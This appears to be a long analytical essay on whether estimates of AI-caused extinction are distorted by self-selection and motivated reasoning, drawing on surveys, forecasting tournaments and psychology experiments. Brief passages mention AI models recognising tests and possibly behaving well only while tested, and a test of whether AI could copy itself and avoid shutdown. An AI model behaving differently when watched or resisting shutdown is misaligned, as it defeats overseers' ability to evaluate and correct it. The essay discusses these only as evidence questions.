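The commenter 1a3orn pointed out, in a passage Noosphere89 also quotes, that a weak early argument drives away the people most likely to criticise the later ones. A movement that opens with a bad argument may therefore face fewer objections afterwards. Email fraudsters benefit from the same effect when they tell an implausible story, because only gullible people reply. 1a3orn added that this can happen without anyone planning it.

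### When the arguments themselves are a biased sample

An outsider can avoid the bias in who joins a group by ignoring how many members hold a view and reading the arguments for herself. This doesn't help if the arguments are also a biased sample. She can weigh each one carefully and still reach the wrong conclusion if she hears only one side.

In 2023 the forecaster Nuño Sempere argued that a small, clever community had spent years developing arguments that AI is dangerous, and that no community had put similar effort into arguments that it isn't. Someone who hears the case and puts the risk at one in a million usually goes back to neuroscience or engineering instead of spending a career refuting it, so the best version of her objection never gets written.

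Members of Sempere's forecasting group compared this selection effect to Christian apologetics. Far more people defend Christianity full-time than attack it full-time, so its defenders have a prepared answer to most objections and can sincerely feel that they are winning the argument. Biologists who answered creationists were once in the same position, and the biologists were right. So a one-sided supply of arguments doesn't show that a view is false, but it makes having an answer to every objection much weaker evidence that the view is true.

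Rob Bensinger, who ran the 2021 poll of safety researchers, replied that selection has only a minor effect. He thought that people may have put more total effort into arguing against AI risk than for it, though mostly in shallower ways, and that the debate was old enough for an imbalance in effort to matter little. If one side works ten times as hard, that makes much less difference when people are looking for the thousandth argument than for the tenth. Anyone worried about bias can spend a little longer looking for the other side's best points. Bensinger added that an organisation that believed in a danger for good reasons would also publish many arguments for it, so the number of arguments doesn't show that they are biased.

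This last point is correct, but it doesn't answer Sempere's complaint that nobody was paid to develop the opposing case. Bensinger's point about diminishing returns is stronger, as long as the debate is still about the same questions. But as Sempere noted, many of the early arguments were about imagined systems quite unlike modern neural networks. Each time the technology changes, people have to work out which of the old arguments still apply, and whichever side puts more effort into that has an advantage again.

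De Cruz reaches a similar conclusion about philosophy of religion. She doesn't think a Christian philosopher should doubt her views just because her upbringing led her to the subject, since this gives her no independent reason to think she reasons badly. De Cruz is more concerned that philosophers of religion mostly compare Christianity with atheism and neglect other religions. She imagines someone who chooses among three answers to a puzzle, then discovers that the book was missing pages and there were really thirty. That person should become less confident, even if she judged the three answers fairly.

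People debating AI may be neglecting the possibility that advanced AI turns out to be important but fairly ordinary, like electricity. Stefan Schubert observed in an online discussion that people with weaker hopes and fears about AI tend to participate less in the debate. A newcomer may therefore hear mostly from people who expect either paradise or extinction.

Some arguments for high credences may go unpublished too. A researcher who discovered an easy way to build a very dangerous system would have good reason to keep quiet about it. But outsiders can't give much weight to an unpublished argument, because they would have to give the same weight to anyone who claimed to have one.

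### Selection among people who are not worried

Selection also affects the groups that people compare with safety researchers. Suppose the least worried tenth of the computer scientists in the original example go into capabilities work. By the same calculation, their average is about 0.5 percent. The two groups' average estimates would then differ by a factor of almost thirty, even though both groups are honest, come from the same population, and read the same articles.

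Real capabilities researchers don't seem to be so strongly selected. In the AI Impacts survey, industry researchers were about as worried as academics, and Coxon himself did capabilities work. But the selection could become stronger. If worried people refuse to build more powerful models, later surveys of the people who do build them will show less concern, even if nobody has become more optimistic.

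Self-selection may also lower the average credence among superforecasters, people with a measured record of unusually accurate predictions. Sceptics often cite their low estimates of AI risk. Some forecasters who became worried may have left forecasting to work on safety, which would remove their higher estimates from the average.

This effect is probably small, because losing a few members changes a large group's average much less than selection changes a small group's. When the most worried tenth of the computer scientists leave for safety work, the average among those who remain falls only from 3 percent to about 2.5 percent. Departures could explain a much lower average among forecasters only if a large share of them had left.

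### What selection discredits

Because safety researchers are self-selected, outsiders have good reason not to treat their average credence as the verdict of experts. Close agreement among the researchers is also weak evidence that they are right, since most of the people who would have disagreed work elsewhere.

Self-selection is no reason to think that any particular argument is wrong. Whether a superintelligent system would resist being switched off depends on how such systems work, not on who finds the idea plausible. A safety researcher who reached 15 percent by studying the arguments doesn't have to lower her estimate merely because her field attracts worried people, but she should if part of her confidence came from her colleagues' agreement or from never having met a sceptic with a good reply. Sempere thought that selection had inflated many people's estimates, and still put his own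 at around ten percent.

An outsider who has no time to study the arguments will find it harder to decide whose estimate to trust. Safety researchers have thought about the question more than most people, but they are a biased sample. Most people in a random sample of computer scientists would have hardly thought about it. A better source would be a randomly chosen group paid to study the subject for several months, with equally capable people paid to argue each side.

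## Motivated reasoning among those who fear AI and those who build it

Self-selection can fill a field with worried people without distorting anyone's judgement. Motivated reasoning, or believing what suits you, is a more personal accusation. A safety researcher who puts the chance of extinction at 15 percent has a salary, friends and a sense of purpose that depend on the danger being real. An engineer at the same company who puts it at 1 percent has shares that would lose much of their value if governments came to accept the researcher's estimate. Each can accuse the other of motivated reasoning.

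Psychologists call reasoning motivated when a person's wishes influence it, usually without her noticing. Kunda (1990), in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, distinguishes the wish to be accurate from the wish to reach a particular conclusion. The accusations about AI concern the second kind of wish.

Kunda argues that people can believe what they want to only if they can build a case for it that would convince a neutral observer. Their wishes affect which memories and rules of thumb come to mind while they build it. For example, a student who wants to do well at university may remember her past successes more easily than her failures, then work out a theory of why her personality suits academic life. She doesn't realise that she also knows enough to argue the opposite. Kunda calls this an "illusion of objectivity". Because of it, a person's feeling that she weighed the evidence fairly is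 only weak evidence that she did.

Strong evidence can lead people to accept even conclusions they dislike, so wishes are likely to influence beliefs most when the evidence is thin and ambiguous, as it is for AI-caused extinction.

### Bias, honest error and pretence

A researcher can overestimate the risk without wanting it to be high, for example by misreading an experiment or trusting a colleague's bad argument. Someone else may be insincere and quote a high number he doesn't believe. A motivated reasoner believes her number, so she can't be caught in a lie about it, and asking her to be honest doesn't help.

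Honest error is hard to tell apart from motivated reasoning. Kunda describes how critics in the 1970s showed they could explain the supposed evidence for motivated reasoning without appealing to motives. Suppose a student with excellent marks fails an exam and says it was unfair. She may be protecting her pride, but given her record, an unfair exam might be the more likely explanation. Similarly, an engineer who owns shares in an AI company may find extinction implausible only because he has spent ten years watching AI systems fail at simple tasks.

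In a laboratory, researchers can avoid this problem by changing what people want without changing what they know, but they cannot randomly assign computer scientists to ten years in AI safety.

### Whether the warnings are marketing

Some critics say people at AI companies don't believe their own warnings. Talk of extinction could attract investors, because a product that might kill everyone must be very powerful. A reader of Newport's essay suggested another motive, that the largest companies want regulation because it would keep smaller competitors out. A second reader replied that the cost of computing already keeps them out. A third thought regulation would still add a barrier, because a start-up can buy chips more easily than it can build a specialised legal department.

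Jacob Coxon's resignation is a good test of the charge that people warn about AI to promote their companies for profit, because he gave up money. He told Axios that Anthropic's staff must stay for six months before their shares become theirs to keep. He left after four, so he no longer had anything to gain by "juicing up Anthropic's valuation". If profit had been his motive, he could have waited two months, kept the shares and published the same warning.

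He still owns shares in OpenAI, his previous employer, so he could profit if talk of extinction makes all AI companies look more valuable. But he also suggested a temporary ban on improving AI models, which seems unlikely to raise OpenAI's share price. He may have wanted attention, but he could hardly have counted on his post getting more than 115 million views.

Axios contrasts Coxon with researchers, particularly from Google, who resigned over safety after years of work, presumably once their shares had vested. They gave up less by leaving. But anyone who still owned shares when speaking out had a financial reason to keep quiet, since a warning that led to strict regulation would lower the shares' value.

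None of this shows that people who stayed, such as Evan Hubinger, are sincere. But Hubinger told the public that his employer had no plan for aligning superintelligence, which is bad advertising for the company. Newport responded by suggesting that Congress intervene and endorsed a call to boycott Anthropic's and OpenAI's consumer products. Eliezer Yudkowsky also gave similar warnings long before either company existed.

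A company could still benefit from warnings that its staff sincerely believe. It might let frightened researchers speak freely because their warnings make it look responsible or make its products sound impressive. Marketing would then help explain which warnings the public hears, but not why the researchers are afraid.

### Motives to believe that the risk is high

One critic in an online discussion argued that the job security and social status of safety researchers depend entirely on the risk being high. Their employers also have to convince donors that there is a danger. A researcher who has publicly predicted disaster may want to be proved right, and one whose friends all work in the field may fear losing them. Perhaps most importantly, people who think they are helping to save humanity have a sense of mission that few jobs offer.

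Safety researchers reply that anyone who wanted to get rich or famous would have chosen a different career. Their skills are also in demand, so a researcher who decided the risk was negligible could find a well-paid job making AI more capable. This is a good answer to the claim that they fear unemployment, but it doesn't address status, friendship or the sense of mission. The point about money is also less convincing for safety researchers at AI companies. One commenter on Joe Carlsmith's post about joining Anthropic put the company's offers to mid-level engineers and researchers at about $550,000 a year.

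Many worried people also say they would love to be wrong. They tend to be enthusiastic about technology and hope that AI will cure diseases and perhaps even ageing. One wrote of being strongly tempted to overrate the arguments that AI is safe, because accepting them would mean humanity could go ahead and build it. Almost nobody wants to believe their children will die. These wishes probably outweigh any benefit from being worried for a newcomer with no job in the field, but the balance is harder to judge for someone who has worked on safety for ten years.

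Career motives also don't favour the highest possible estimate. A safety researcher needs the risk to be high enough to justify her work, but not so high that her work is hopeless. If she works at an AI company, she also benefits from believing that the company makes the world safer. The most comfortable view for her is that the risk is serious and that her team can reduce it. A credence of 10 or 20 percent fits this better than 99 percent does, so suspicion about career motives should fall more on moderate estimates from company staff than on campaigners who think that doom is nearly certain. (Those campaigners have reputations to protect, which is a different motive.)

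People's motives may distort their choice of remedy more than they distort their credence in extinction. Many safety researchers trained in machine learning and enjoy it. A critic in another online discussion observed that these researchers often conclude that more machine learning research is the best way to make AI safe. The critic added that a pause might force them to stop doing it. A researcher could have a reasonable credence in extinction and still reject a pause because it might end their research.

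### Motives to believe that the risk is low

The financial motives of people who build AI are more obvious. A capabilities researcher may own many shares that would lose value if the public decided her work was too dangerous to continue. She may also love the research. And if she accepted that AI is likely to kill everyone, she would have to face the terrible thought that she had spent her career helping to bring about a catastrophe.

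People can avoid believing that AI might cause extinction by not learning the arguments. An online commenter suggested that AI developers do this because knowing more would make them feel guilty and endanger their careers. Severin Field found that few AI researchers know the basic terms of the safety literature, which fits the suggestion, though his sample was mostly academics. Another commenter replied that the arguments are fairly simple and that campaigners have been shouting them at developers for years, so hardly anyone who builds AI can have missed them.

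Several people raised the issue of shares after Carlsmith announced that he was joining Anthropic. One objected that someone who helps decide how Claude should behave shouldn't lose a fortune if he concludes that it is unsafe. Carlsmith agreed that the conflict of interest was real. He pointed out that it is worst for a company's leaders, who own the most shares and have the most influence over decisions that trade profit against safety. He planned to accept the shares anyway, at least for now, partly to fund donations and partly for himself and his family. He said that he might give them up later.

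An Anthropic employee who owns shares wrote that they had often argued inside the company for things that would cost it money, and could not remember ever thinking about the shares while doing so. Another reader replied that people aren't aware of everything that influences them. If Kunda is right that motivated reasoners don't notice their motives influencing them, the reply is the better argument.

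The employee's stronger point was that other things probably biased them much more than the shares did, such as their friends' opinions and the pleasure of having a prestigious job and inside information. If so, safety staff who refused shares would remove only a small part of their bias. Refusing them might still be worthwhile, since outsiders can check whether someone owns shares but not how much that person wants their colleagues' approval.

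Pledging to donate shares only partly removes the financial motive for bias. One employee reported a legally binding pledge to give half of their shares to charity. This reduces the personal gain, but someone who plans to fund malaria nets or safety research may want the share price to rise just as much as someone who plans to spend the money on themselves. Donations from AI company staff also give the wider safety field a financial interest in those companies' success.

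The builders' best defence is that many of them are worried. In the AI Impacts survey, industry researchers gave the same median estimate as academics. If salaries and shares strongly suppressed worry, the industry estimate should be lower, unless something else cancelled the effect. Samuel Marks's claim that senior staff are more concerned than junior staff also counts against a strong effect of money, since senior staff usually have the most money at stake.

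Newport suspects a different motive. He thinks companies could stop building the most dangerous kind of AI agent with almost no effect on their projected revenue, so he doubts greed explains why they continue. His guess is that many of their leaders and staff believe they are summoning a superintelligence that will either heal the world or destroy it, and see themselves as something like prophets. People with this outlook would tend to overestimate the chance of both paradise and extinction, and underestimate the chance that AI turns out to be an ordinary technology. This could explain why some of the people who most fear AI are also building it. But people could also predict extreme outcomes because they have good arguments for them.

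### An explanation that could fit any belief

It is easy to accuse someone of motivated reasoning whatever they believe. Critics can say that a safety researcher who thinks the risk is high is protecting her career, or that she wants to please the company that pays her if she thinks it is low. They can say that an optimistic engineer is thinking of his shares, or that a pessimistic one is advertising his product or exaggerating his own importance. People who study climate change or nuclear war can face similar accusations.

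If an explanation would fit the opposite belief equally well, we have no reason to think it explains the belief a person actually holds. People in the AI debate may still be biased, but having a motive is poor evidence of bias, since nearly everyone in the debate has one. To make progress, the accuser has to say in which direction the motive should shift a person's estimate, by how much, and what we would see if it had no effect.

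### Experiments on wishful thinking

In *Anticipatory Anxiety and Wishful Thinking*, Engelmann, Lebreton and colleagues (2024) ran five experiments with 1,714 participants to test whether people underestimate the chance of something unpleasant.

In the first experiment, each participant sat in a laboratory in Amsterdam with an electrode on one wrist. A striped pattern appeared on a screen for 0.15 seconds, and the participant had to say whether it tilted left or right. Before each trial, the participant learned which tilt would carry a one-in-three chance of an electric shock within the next eight seconds. The participant's answer had no effect on the shock and could earn a bonus of up to €20, so the best strategy was to answer as accurately as possible.

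Participants were right 72.3 percent of the time when the pattern was safe and 68.6 percent of the time when it was dangerous. A general preference for one direction can't explain the gap, because the researchers kept switching which direction was dangerous. In later experiments, online participants risked losing money.

| Experiment | Participants | Unpleasant outcome | Task | Extra accuracy on safe patterns, in percentage points |
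| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 60 | electric shock | tilt of one pattern | 4 |
| 2 | 221 | losing £0.10 or £5 | tilt of one pattern | 17 |
| 3 | 426 | losing £1 | overall tilt of eight patterns | 4 |
| 4 | 407 | losing £1 | more red or more blue dots | 8 |
| 5, losses | 300 | losing £0.50 | tilt of one pattern | 14 |
| 5, gains | 300 | missing a gain of £0.50 | tilt of one pattern | −5 |

Across the first four experiments, accuracy averaged 78.1 percent for safe patterns and 69.8 percent for dangerous ones. The gap was larger when the patterns were harder to make out, which supports the idea that wishful thinking increases with ambiguity.

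Paying people more for correct answers didn't generally reduce the bias. In the second experiment, the gap was about 17 points whether the bonus was £0.10 or £8. But in the fourth experiment, participants had up to 40 seconds to look at 100 dots, and those who sometimes counted the dots became less biased when the bonus was high. Those who always counted showed little bias. So wanting to be accurate seems to reduce bias when people can use extra effort to get better evidence.

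AI-caused extinction is unpleasant to think about and the evidence is ambiguous, so these results suggest that most people will underestimate its likelihood, including AI builders, the public and even worried newcomers. But participants were judging what they had just seen, and any shock or loss would follow within seconds, whereas extinction may be decades away. People who hardly think about extinction also have no anxiety to relieve. And participants had no control over the outcome, while a safety researcher hopes to influence it and gains a career from the threat.

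The wishful thinking measured in the first experiment is too small to explain why one researcher gives extinction a probability of 1 percent and another gives it 50 percent. On average, participants gave a probability of 48.6 percent to having seen the dangerous pattern, when the true frequency was 50 percent. A bias that reduced the odds of extinction in the same proportion would turn a credence of 10 percent into about 9.5 percent. The bias was larger in some of the other experiments, and Engelmann and colleagues warn that its size depends heavily on context.

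### Evidence of bias towards alarm

When Engelmann and colleagues described the money as a possible gain instead of a possible loss, the bias reversed. Participants became about 5 points *more* accurate when the pattern meant no gain, as if they expected to be disappointed. They may have been insuring themselves, since reporting the disappointing pattern gave them a chance of winning the accuracy bonus if no gain came. The reversal was small and statistically insignificant among people who said they liked taking risks, which supports this explanation.

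Some people also expect the worst so that they won't be disappointed, which psychologists call defensive pessimism. Participants who scored higher on a questionnaire about this habit tended to show less wishful thinking, although the link was statistically significant only after the researchers excluded those who had struggled with the instructions. A few participants consistently leaned towards the unpleasant answer. So we can't infer from a general tendency towards optimism how any particular AI researcher is biased.

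Evidence for wishful thinking in general is also mixed. Engelmann and colleagues review earlier laboratory studies, most of which involved possible gains. Several of these studies found no wishful thinking. Other studies suggested that people give less attention to bad news about their own future than to good news, but critics have shown that unbiased reasoning could produce the same results.

Anxiety is another reason to expect false alarms. The psychiatrist Randolph Nesse compares it to a smoke detector, which people set to go off too easily because a false alarm over burnt toast is a minor nuisance and a missed fire can kill them. It makes sense to treat a ten percent chance of extinction as an emergency. But a person who notices her own fear may mistake it for evidence that the chance is higher.

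### Tests that could separate the explanations

Carlsmith worried about AI before he took a job at Anthropic, and Yudkowsky and Geoffrey Hinton worried about it before they became famous as critics, so neither the job nor the fame can explain how their worries began. A motive that arises later can still sustain a belief, because a researcher who concluded after ten years that the risk was tiny would have to admit it to her colleagues and donors.

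Some founders of AI companies feared AI before they owned shares in an AI company, so the shares didn't cause their fear. But owning shares may have made it easier for them to conclude that the safest response was to build AI themselves.

Giving up money is good evidence that someone is sincere, but much weaker evidence that he is unbiased. Coxon and Nate Soares both gave up money because of their beliefs, but so did the follower of Harold Camping who paid for advertisements about Judgment Day. A sacrifice can even give someone a new motive to keep believing, since people don't like to think they gave something up for nothing. So what Coxon believed before he resigned is better evidence than what he says now.

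It would also help to know whether people change their estimates when the evidence is reassuring. Suppose a researcher gives extinction a probability of ten percent, and expects a new model to pass a safety test with a probability of 80 percent. If a failure would raise her credence to 20 percent, then a pass should lower it to

(0.10 − 0.20 × 0.20) ÷ 0.80 = 0.075

or 7.5 percent. Her present credence has to equal the average of the two possible later ones, weighted by how likely each result is. Someone who would become more worried after a failure but no less worried after a pass is reasoning badly. So is an optimist who finds every pass reassuring and dismisses every failure as a minor bug.

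Coxon told Axios that recent hacking incidents involving AI companies' models had made the danger evident. Newport mentions that OpenAI scanned tens of millions of records of coding agents at work and found no high-severity incidents. If the hacking incidents should make people more worried, the scan's results should make them at least slightly less worried. The two effects need not be equally large, because millions of routine tasks reveal little about how a superintelligence would behave.

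Researchers also have a legitimate reason not to be reassured by good test results. Coxon said that models now recognise when people are testing them, and reason about it. A model that recognises a test might behave well only during the test. But researchers could use the same argument to dismiss any reassuring result. A researcher can guard against this by writing down in advance which results would lower her estimate, such as good behaviour in situations the model couldn't recognise as tests.

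Nobody seems to have tracked whether people's views change after they join an AI company. Researchers could ask applicants for their credences in AI-caused extinction before any hiring decision, then ask again two years later and compare those who narrowly got the job with those who narrowly missed it. If the views of those hired had changed more, something about the job would probably be responsible.

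Even this study couldn't distinguish bias from learning, because new staff see confidential evidence. One solution would be to compare colleagues on the same team, some with shares and some with higher salaries instead. They would see the same models, so if the shareholders became less worried than the others, the shares would be a likely cause. The company would have to assign the shares at random, because people who choose them are probably already more optimistic about AI.

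### What a motive does to someone's testimony

Suppose a listener thinks there is a ten percent chance that superintelligence built with today's methods would kill everyone. She then hears a researcher warn that it would. How much more worried she should become depends on how likely the researcher was to give that warning if it were true, compared with if it were false.

| Researcher | Chance of warning if the claim is true | Chance of warning if it is false | Listener's credence after the warning |
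| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Has nothing at stake | 80% | 20% | 31% |
| Has a career that depends on the danger | 95% | 80% | 12% |
| Would warn people whatever the evidence | 100% | 100% | 10% |
| Loses money by warning people | 40% | 5% | 47% |

A motive to exaggerate makes a warning less informative, but it never lowers the listener's credence in extinction below ten percent. Even if a researcher would have warned her regardless, the warning gives her no reason to think AI is safe. A warning that costs the speaker money deserves more attention than one from a neutral observer, which is why Coxon's resignation had such an effect. Reassurance also deserves more attention when it goes against the speaker's interests. If a researcher whose career depends on the danger announced that there was nothing to worry about, the listener's credence should fall to less than 3 percent.

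Real speakers are harder to place in the table. Hubinger's job depends on the danger, but his employer's success depends on people trusting it to build AI. An outsider has to guess which motive is stronger before she can decide how much to trust his warning.

### Debunking arguments

The genetic fallacy is concluding that a belief is false because of where it came from. The chemist August Kekulé said he discovered the ring structure of benzene after daydreaming about a snake biting its own tail. A daydream is poor evidence about molecules, but the structure was right. Similarly, a safety researcher who believes in the danger from AI only because the belief gives her life meaning could still be right.

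Debunking arguments have a more modest conclusion, that a belief loses its justification because of how it was formed. White (2010), in *You just believe that because*, begins with a case where the explanation for a belief is also a good reason for it. He believes that his friend Tom's new baby is a boy, partly because he remembers that the baby's name is Owen. By contrast, if somebody tells a safety researcher that she believes in the danger only because of her salary, that explanation gives her no reason to believe in it.

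*Irrelevant Influences* (Vavova, 2016) discusses when such an explanation should make people less confident. Its main example is the philosopher G. A. Cohen, who chose to study at Oxford instead of Harvard in 1961. He later noticed that Oxford philosophers of his generation tended to accept a distinction between two kinds of truth, while Harvard philosophers tended to reject it, although both groups knew the same arguments. Studying at Oxford was no reason to accept the distinction, so Cohen was disturbed that he probably accepted it because he had studied there.

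Some philosophers think that he had nothing to worry about. If his arguments were good, they stayed good after he learned how he had come to accept them, and he could consider himself lucky to have gone to Oxford. Vavova replies that this would also allow people to ignore the most damning evidence of their own mistakes. If you found out that a hypnotist had made you believe that Portland is the capital of Maine, you should doubt it, even though the hypnotist has nothing to do with Maine. (The capital is Augusta.)

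Yet irrelevant factors influence almost everything people believe. If any such influence were enough to undermine a belief, hardly anyone could be confident of anything. Vavova concludes that learning about an influence should make us less confident only when it gives us evidence that we have made a mistake.

As Vavova describes it, White is more sceptical of these arguments. He thinks an irrelevant influence is troubling only because of something else that comes with it, such as disagreement among intelligent people. On this view, a safety researcher should worry that capable engineers have heard her arguments and rejected them, and the accusation about her salary adds little. This seems right when the accuser knows only that she has a salary. But if someone showed that researchers with the same evidence gave higher estimates of the risk when their jobs depended on it, that would be evidence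 of error even if nobody disagreed with her.

Existing tests don't come close to showing that motives have misled either safety researchers or builders. Both groups have learned only that they have motives which could mislead them. That is a good reason to check their reasoning again, and perhaps to be a little less confident in the meantime, but it isn't enough to justify replacing an estimate of 15 percent with one of 1 percent, or the other way round.

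Ballantyne (2015), in *Debunking Biased Thinkers (Including Ourselves)*, asks how often people can reasonably keep their own view by attributing bias to those who disagree. The difficulty is that people notice bias in others much more readily than in themselves, a tendency the psychologist Emily Pronin calls the bias blind spot. An engineer who dismisses safety researchers as biased by their careers should ask whether his own shares bias him too. Doing so will often lower his confidence in his own judgment as much as in theirs.

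Checking one's own reasoning is difficult. Kunda reviews experiments by the psychologist Philip Tetlock in which participants were less biased if they learned, before seeing the evidence, that they would have to justify their judgements to other people. Learning this afterwards made no difference. A researcher who rereads the arguments that convinced her ten years ago may therefore achieve very little, even if she tries hard to be fair. She would do better to look at new evidence, and to decide before she sees it how she will explain her verdict to somebody who disagrees.

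## Whether a credence above ten percent is reasonable

In a recent BBC interview, Geoffrey Hinton called a ten percent chance of doom "not unreasonable", but added that "nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate". The economist Tim Harford quotes the interview in *The problem with P(doom)* (2026) and asks what a sensible estimate would look like.

We can test a weather forecaster by checking whether it rains on about a tenth of the days to which she gives a ten percent chance of rain. Credences in human extinction can't be tested this way, because extinction can happen only once and nobody would be left to check the forecast.

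Survival wouldn't be strong evidence against a ten percent credence either. Suppose an outsider equally trusts a researcher who puts the chance of extinction by 2036 at ten percent and a sceptic who puts it at 0.1 percent. Both think survival more likely, so if everyone is alive in 2036, her trust should shift only from 50:50 to about 47:53 in the sceptic's favour. Had the researcher said 90 percent, her trust in him would fall to 9 percent.

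An outsider can judge a credence above ten percent only indirectly, by checking whether the person's credences fit together, how accurate people with similar views have been on related questions, whether any past cases provide a basis for a figure, and how good the argument is.

### Coherence

Credences are coherent if they obey the laws of probability. For example, nobody should think extinction more likely within ten years than within thirty. If Hubinger thinks only superintelligence could kill everyone, his figure also requires him to give superintelligence more than a ten percent chance of arriving within the decade.

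People can fail this test simply because of how the question is worded. The Forecasting Research Institute asked members of the public how likely extinction was. A reader of the institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* noticed that the public's estimates were about a million times lower when given as odds, such as "1 in 1,000", than when given as percentages. Percentages may draw people towards numbers between 1 and 99. Another reader suspected that the examples of very unlikely events in the odds version had lowered the estimates.

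An employee of the institute expected a smaller effect among experts, most of whom already had settled views, but the first reader pointed out that an effect a thousand times smaller would still matter a lot. A researcher who says "ten percent" could at least ask herself whether she would also say "nine to one against".

Coherence doesn't take anyone very far, because a person can be perfectly coherent at 0.01 percent or at 90.

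### The forecasting tournament of 2022

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament for 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on AI, nuclear war, biological threats and existential risk in general. They forecast dozens of outcomes, explained their reasoning and tried to persuade one another. Because forecasts about 2100 could not be scored in time to award prizes, the institute also experimented with paying people for persuasive explanations and for predicting what other participants would say.

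| Outcome by 2100 | Superforecasters' median | Experts' median |
| --- | --- | --- |
| More than a tenth of humanity dies within five years, from any cause | 9% | 20% |
| Humanity goes extinct, from any cause | 1% | 6% |
| AI causes extinction | 0.38% | 3% |

The experts in the last row are the AI specialists. The typical member of either group put the probability of AI-caused extinction well below ten percent, even over a period of almost eighty years.

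The experts and superforecasters disagreed more about AI than about any other threat, and months of debate changed few minds. Participants later gave mundane reasons for this. One had spent 90 minutes on a single forecast about pandemics and often waited more than a week for comments, by which time he had forgotten his reasoning. Another said that no conversation in a comment thread had ever changed his mind, and wished the teams could have used video calls. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with 19 percent of the superforecasters.

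About 42 percent of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9 percent of the superforecasters, so self-selection could explain part of the gap between the two groups' forecasts.

### How the forecasts turned out

By September 2025, the answers to 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that the superforecasters and the experts had both underestimated AI, the superforecasters by more. AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which the superforecasters had given a 2.3 percent chance and the experts 8.6 percent. Across that question and three AI benchmarks, the superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7 percent, and the experts 24.6 percent.

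So the experts assigned about two and a half times as much probability to what happened as the other group did. An outsider who had trusted both groups equally should now trust the experts more, by odds of about 5 to 2. If she averages the two groups' figures for AI-caused extinction using those odds as weights, her own credence rises from 1.7 to 2.3 percent. She shouldn't treat the four results as separate tests, because they all reflect the same surprise about language models. Even if she did, the odds would be about 65 to 1 and her credence would rise only to the experts' 3 percent.

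It isn't clear that she should update even this much. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. They overestimated progress in green hydrogen and carbon capture, so they don't simply underrate new technology. The correlations between participants' short-run accuracy and their estimates of long-term risk were also all close to zero.

Some excellent forecasters are much more worried. According to a reader of *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*, 13 members of Samotsvety, a forecasting group with an outstanding record, put the chance that misaligned AI takes over by 2100 at 25 percent. A takeover needn't kill everyone, but a good record can clearly support higher numbers than the superforecasters'.

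### Forecasts from 2026

The institute now surveys a regular panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. For *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), it asked them in May and June about a catastrophe in which AI kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. In one scenario, AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant, while in another it matches or beats the best humans at mental and physical tasks.

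Four leading AI models have since answered a similar question. The institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) introduced the Automated AI Risk Outlook, a regularly updated dashboard that shows the median of their answers.

| Who made the forecast | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Experts, assuming slow AI progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Experts, without assumptions about progress | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
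| Experts, assuming rapid AI progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| Four AI models, September 2026 | 0.47% | 6% | 12.3% |

Even the experts who assume rapid progress give ten percent only to the deaths of a tenth of humanity, and only by 2100. Hubinger gives more than that to the death of everyone by 2036. (The dashboard's announcement contrasts the experts with Dario Amodei, but mistakes his 25 percent for an estimate of extinction.)

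The AI models' forecasts for 2050 ranged from 1.5 percent to 7.5 percent. About two weeks after the launch, Harford gave their median for that year as less than 5 percent, so the figure may have fallen by then.

AI models now forecast ordinary events about as well as the best humans, but *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that top human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. In the summer of 2026, they gave AI a 5 percent chance of solving a Millennium Problem, one of seven famous mathematical problems, before the end of the year. OpenAI's agents solved one in September.

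Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, finds the same pattern in other forecasts. In a survey from December 2024, the typical AI researcher didn't expect AI to solve such a problem until about 2054. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, experts did better, and the leaders of AI companies were only slightly too optimistic. This is a good reason to take safety researchers at those companies seriously when they say that superintelligence may be close, but a much weaker reason to believe their claims about what it would do.

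Estimates for lesser catastrophes are much higher. In MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, experts judged that 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk each had more than a ten percent chance of causing catastrophic harm by 2030, defined as at least a million deaths or $100 billion in damage.

### What sceptics and worried experts disagree about

In April and May 2023, the institute tried again to find out why people disagree. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe the project in *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*. For eight weeks, 11 sceptics and 11 people worried about AI read, debated in writing and held video calls. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. The typical sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the typical worried participant spent 31.

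The sceptics' median estimate of the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100 was 0.1 percent at the start and 0.12 percent at the end. The worried group's median fell from 25 to 20 percent. Misunderstanding probably doesn't explain the remaining disagreement, because each group could summarise the other's arguments well.

Both groups thought powerful AI was likely to arrive this century. The sceptics gave a 90 percent chance to AI outperforming humans at nearly all economically useful thinking by 2100, and the worried group gave 88 percent. But the worried group expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, while the sceptics expected this in 2450.

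The two groups' forecasts for the next thousand years were surprisingly close. The sceptics gave a 30 percent chance that AI would cause extinction, a large fall in population or widespread misery, and the worried group gave 40 percent. Much of their disagreement was therefore about how soon such outcomes could happen.

The groups also looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models, or a similar organisation would find that AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. They expected the answer to close only about a twentieth of the gap between them. The sceptics generally wanted to see dangerous behaviour in the real world, whereas the worried group cared more about progress in alignment research. Members of both groups said they would also be influenced by whether their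 peers changed their minds.

### Base rates

A base rate is how often something has happened in similar cases, and the two groups in the collaboration started from different ones. The sceptics started from the fact that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried group started from cases where humans, a more intelligent species, arrived on new continents and often drove large mammals to extinction.

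Neither comparison fits very well. Humans design AI systems and decide when to release them, whereas mammoths had no such control over humans. But past change was slow in a world where humans did all the thinking, so its pace may be a poor guide to a world where they don't.

Arithmetic can't choose between such comparisons. Laplace's rule of succession is an old formula for estimating the chance of an event that has never happened. If it hasn't happened in n years, the chance of it happening in the next m is

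m ÷ (n + m + 1)

Researchers have worked on AI for about 70 years without causing extinction, so Laplace's rule of succession puts the chance of extinction in the next ten years at 10 ÷ 81, or 12 percent. If we instead count the roughly 300,000 years that humans have survived, the same rule gives about 0.003 percent.

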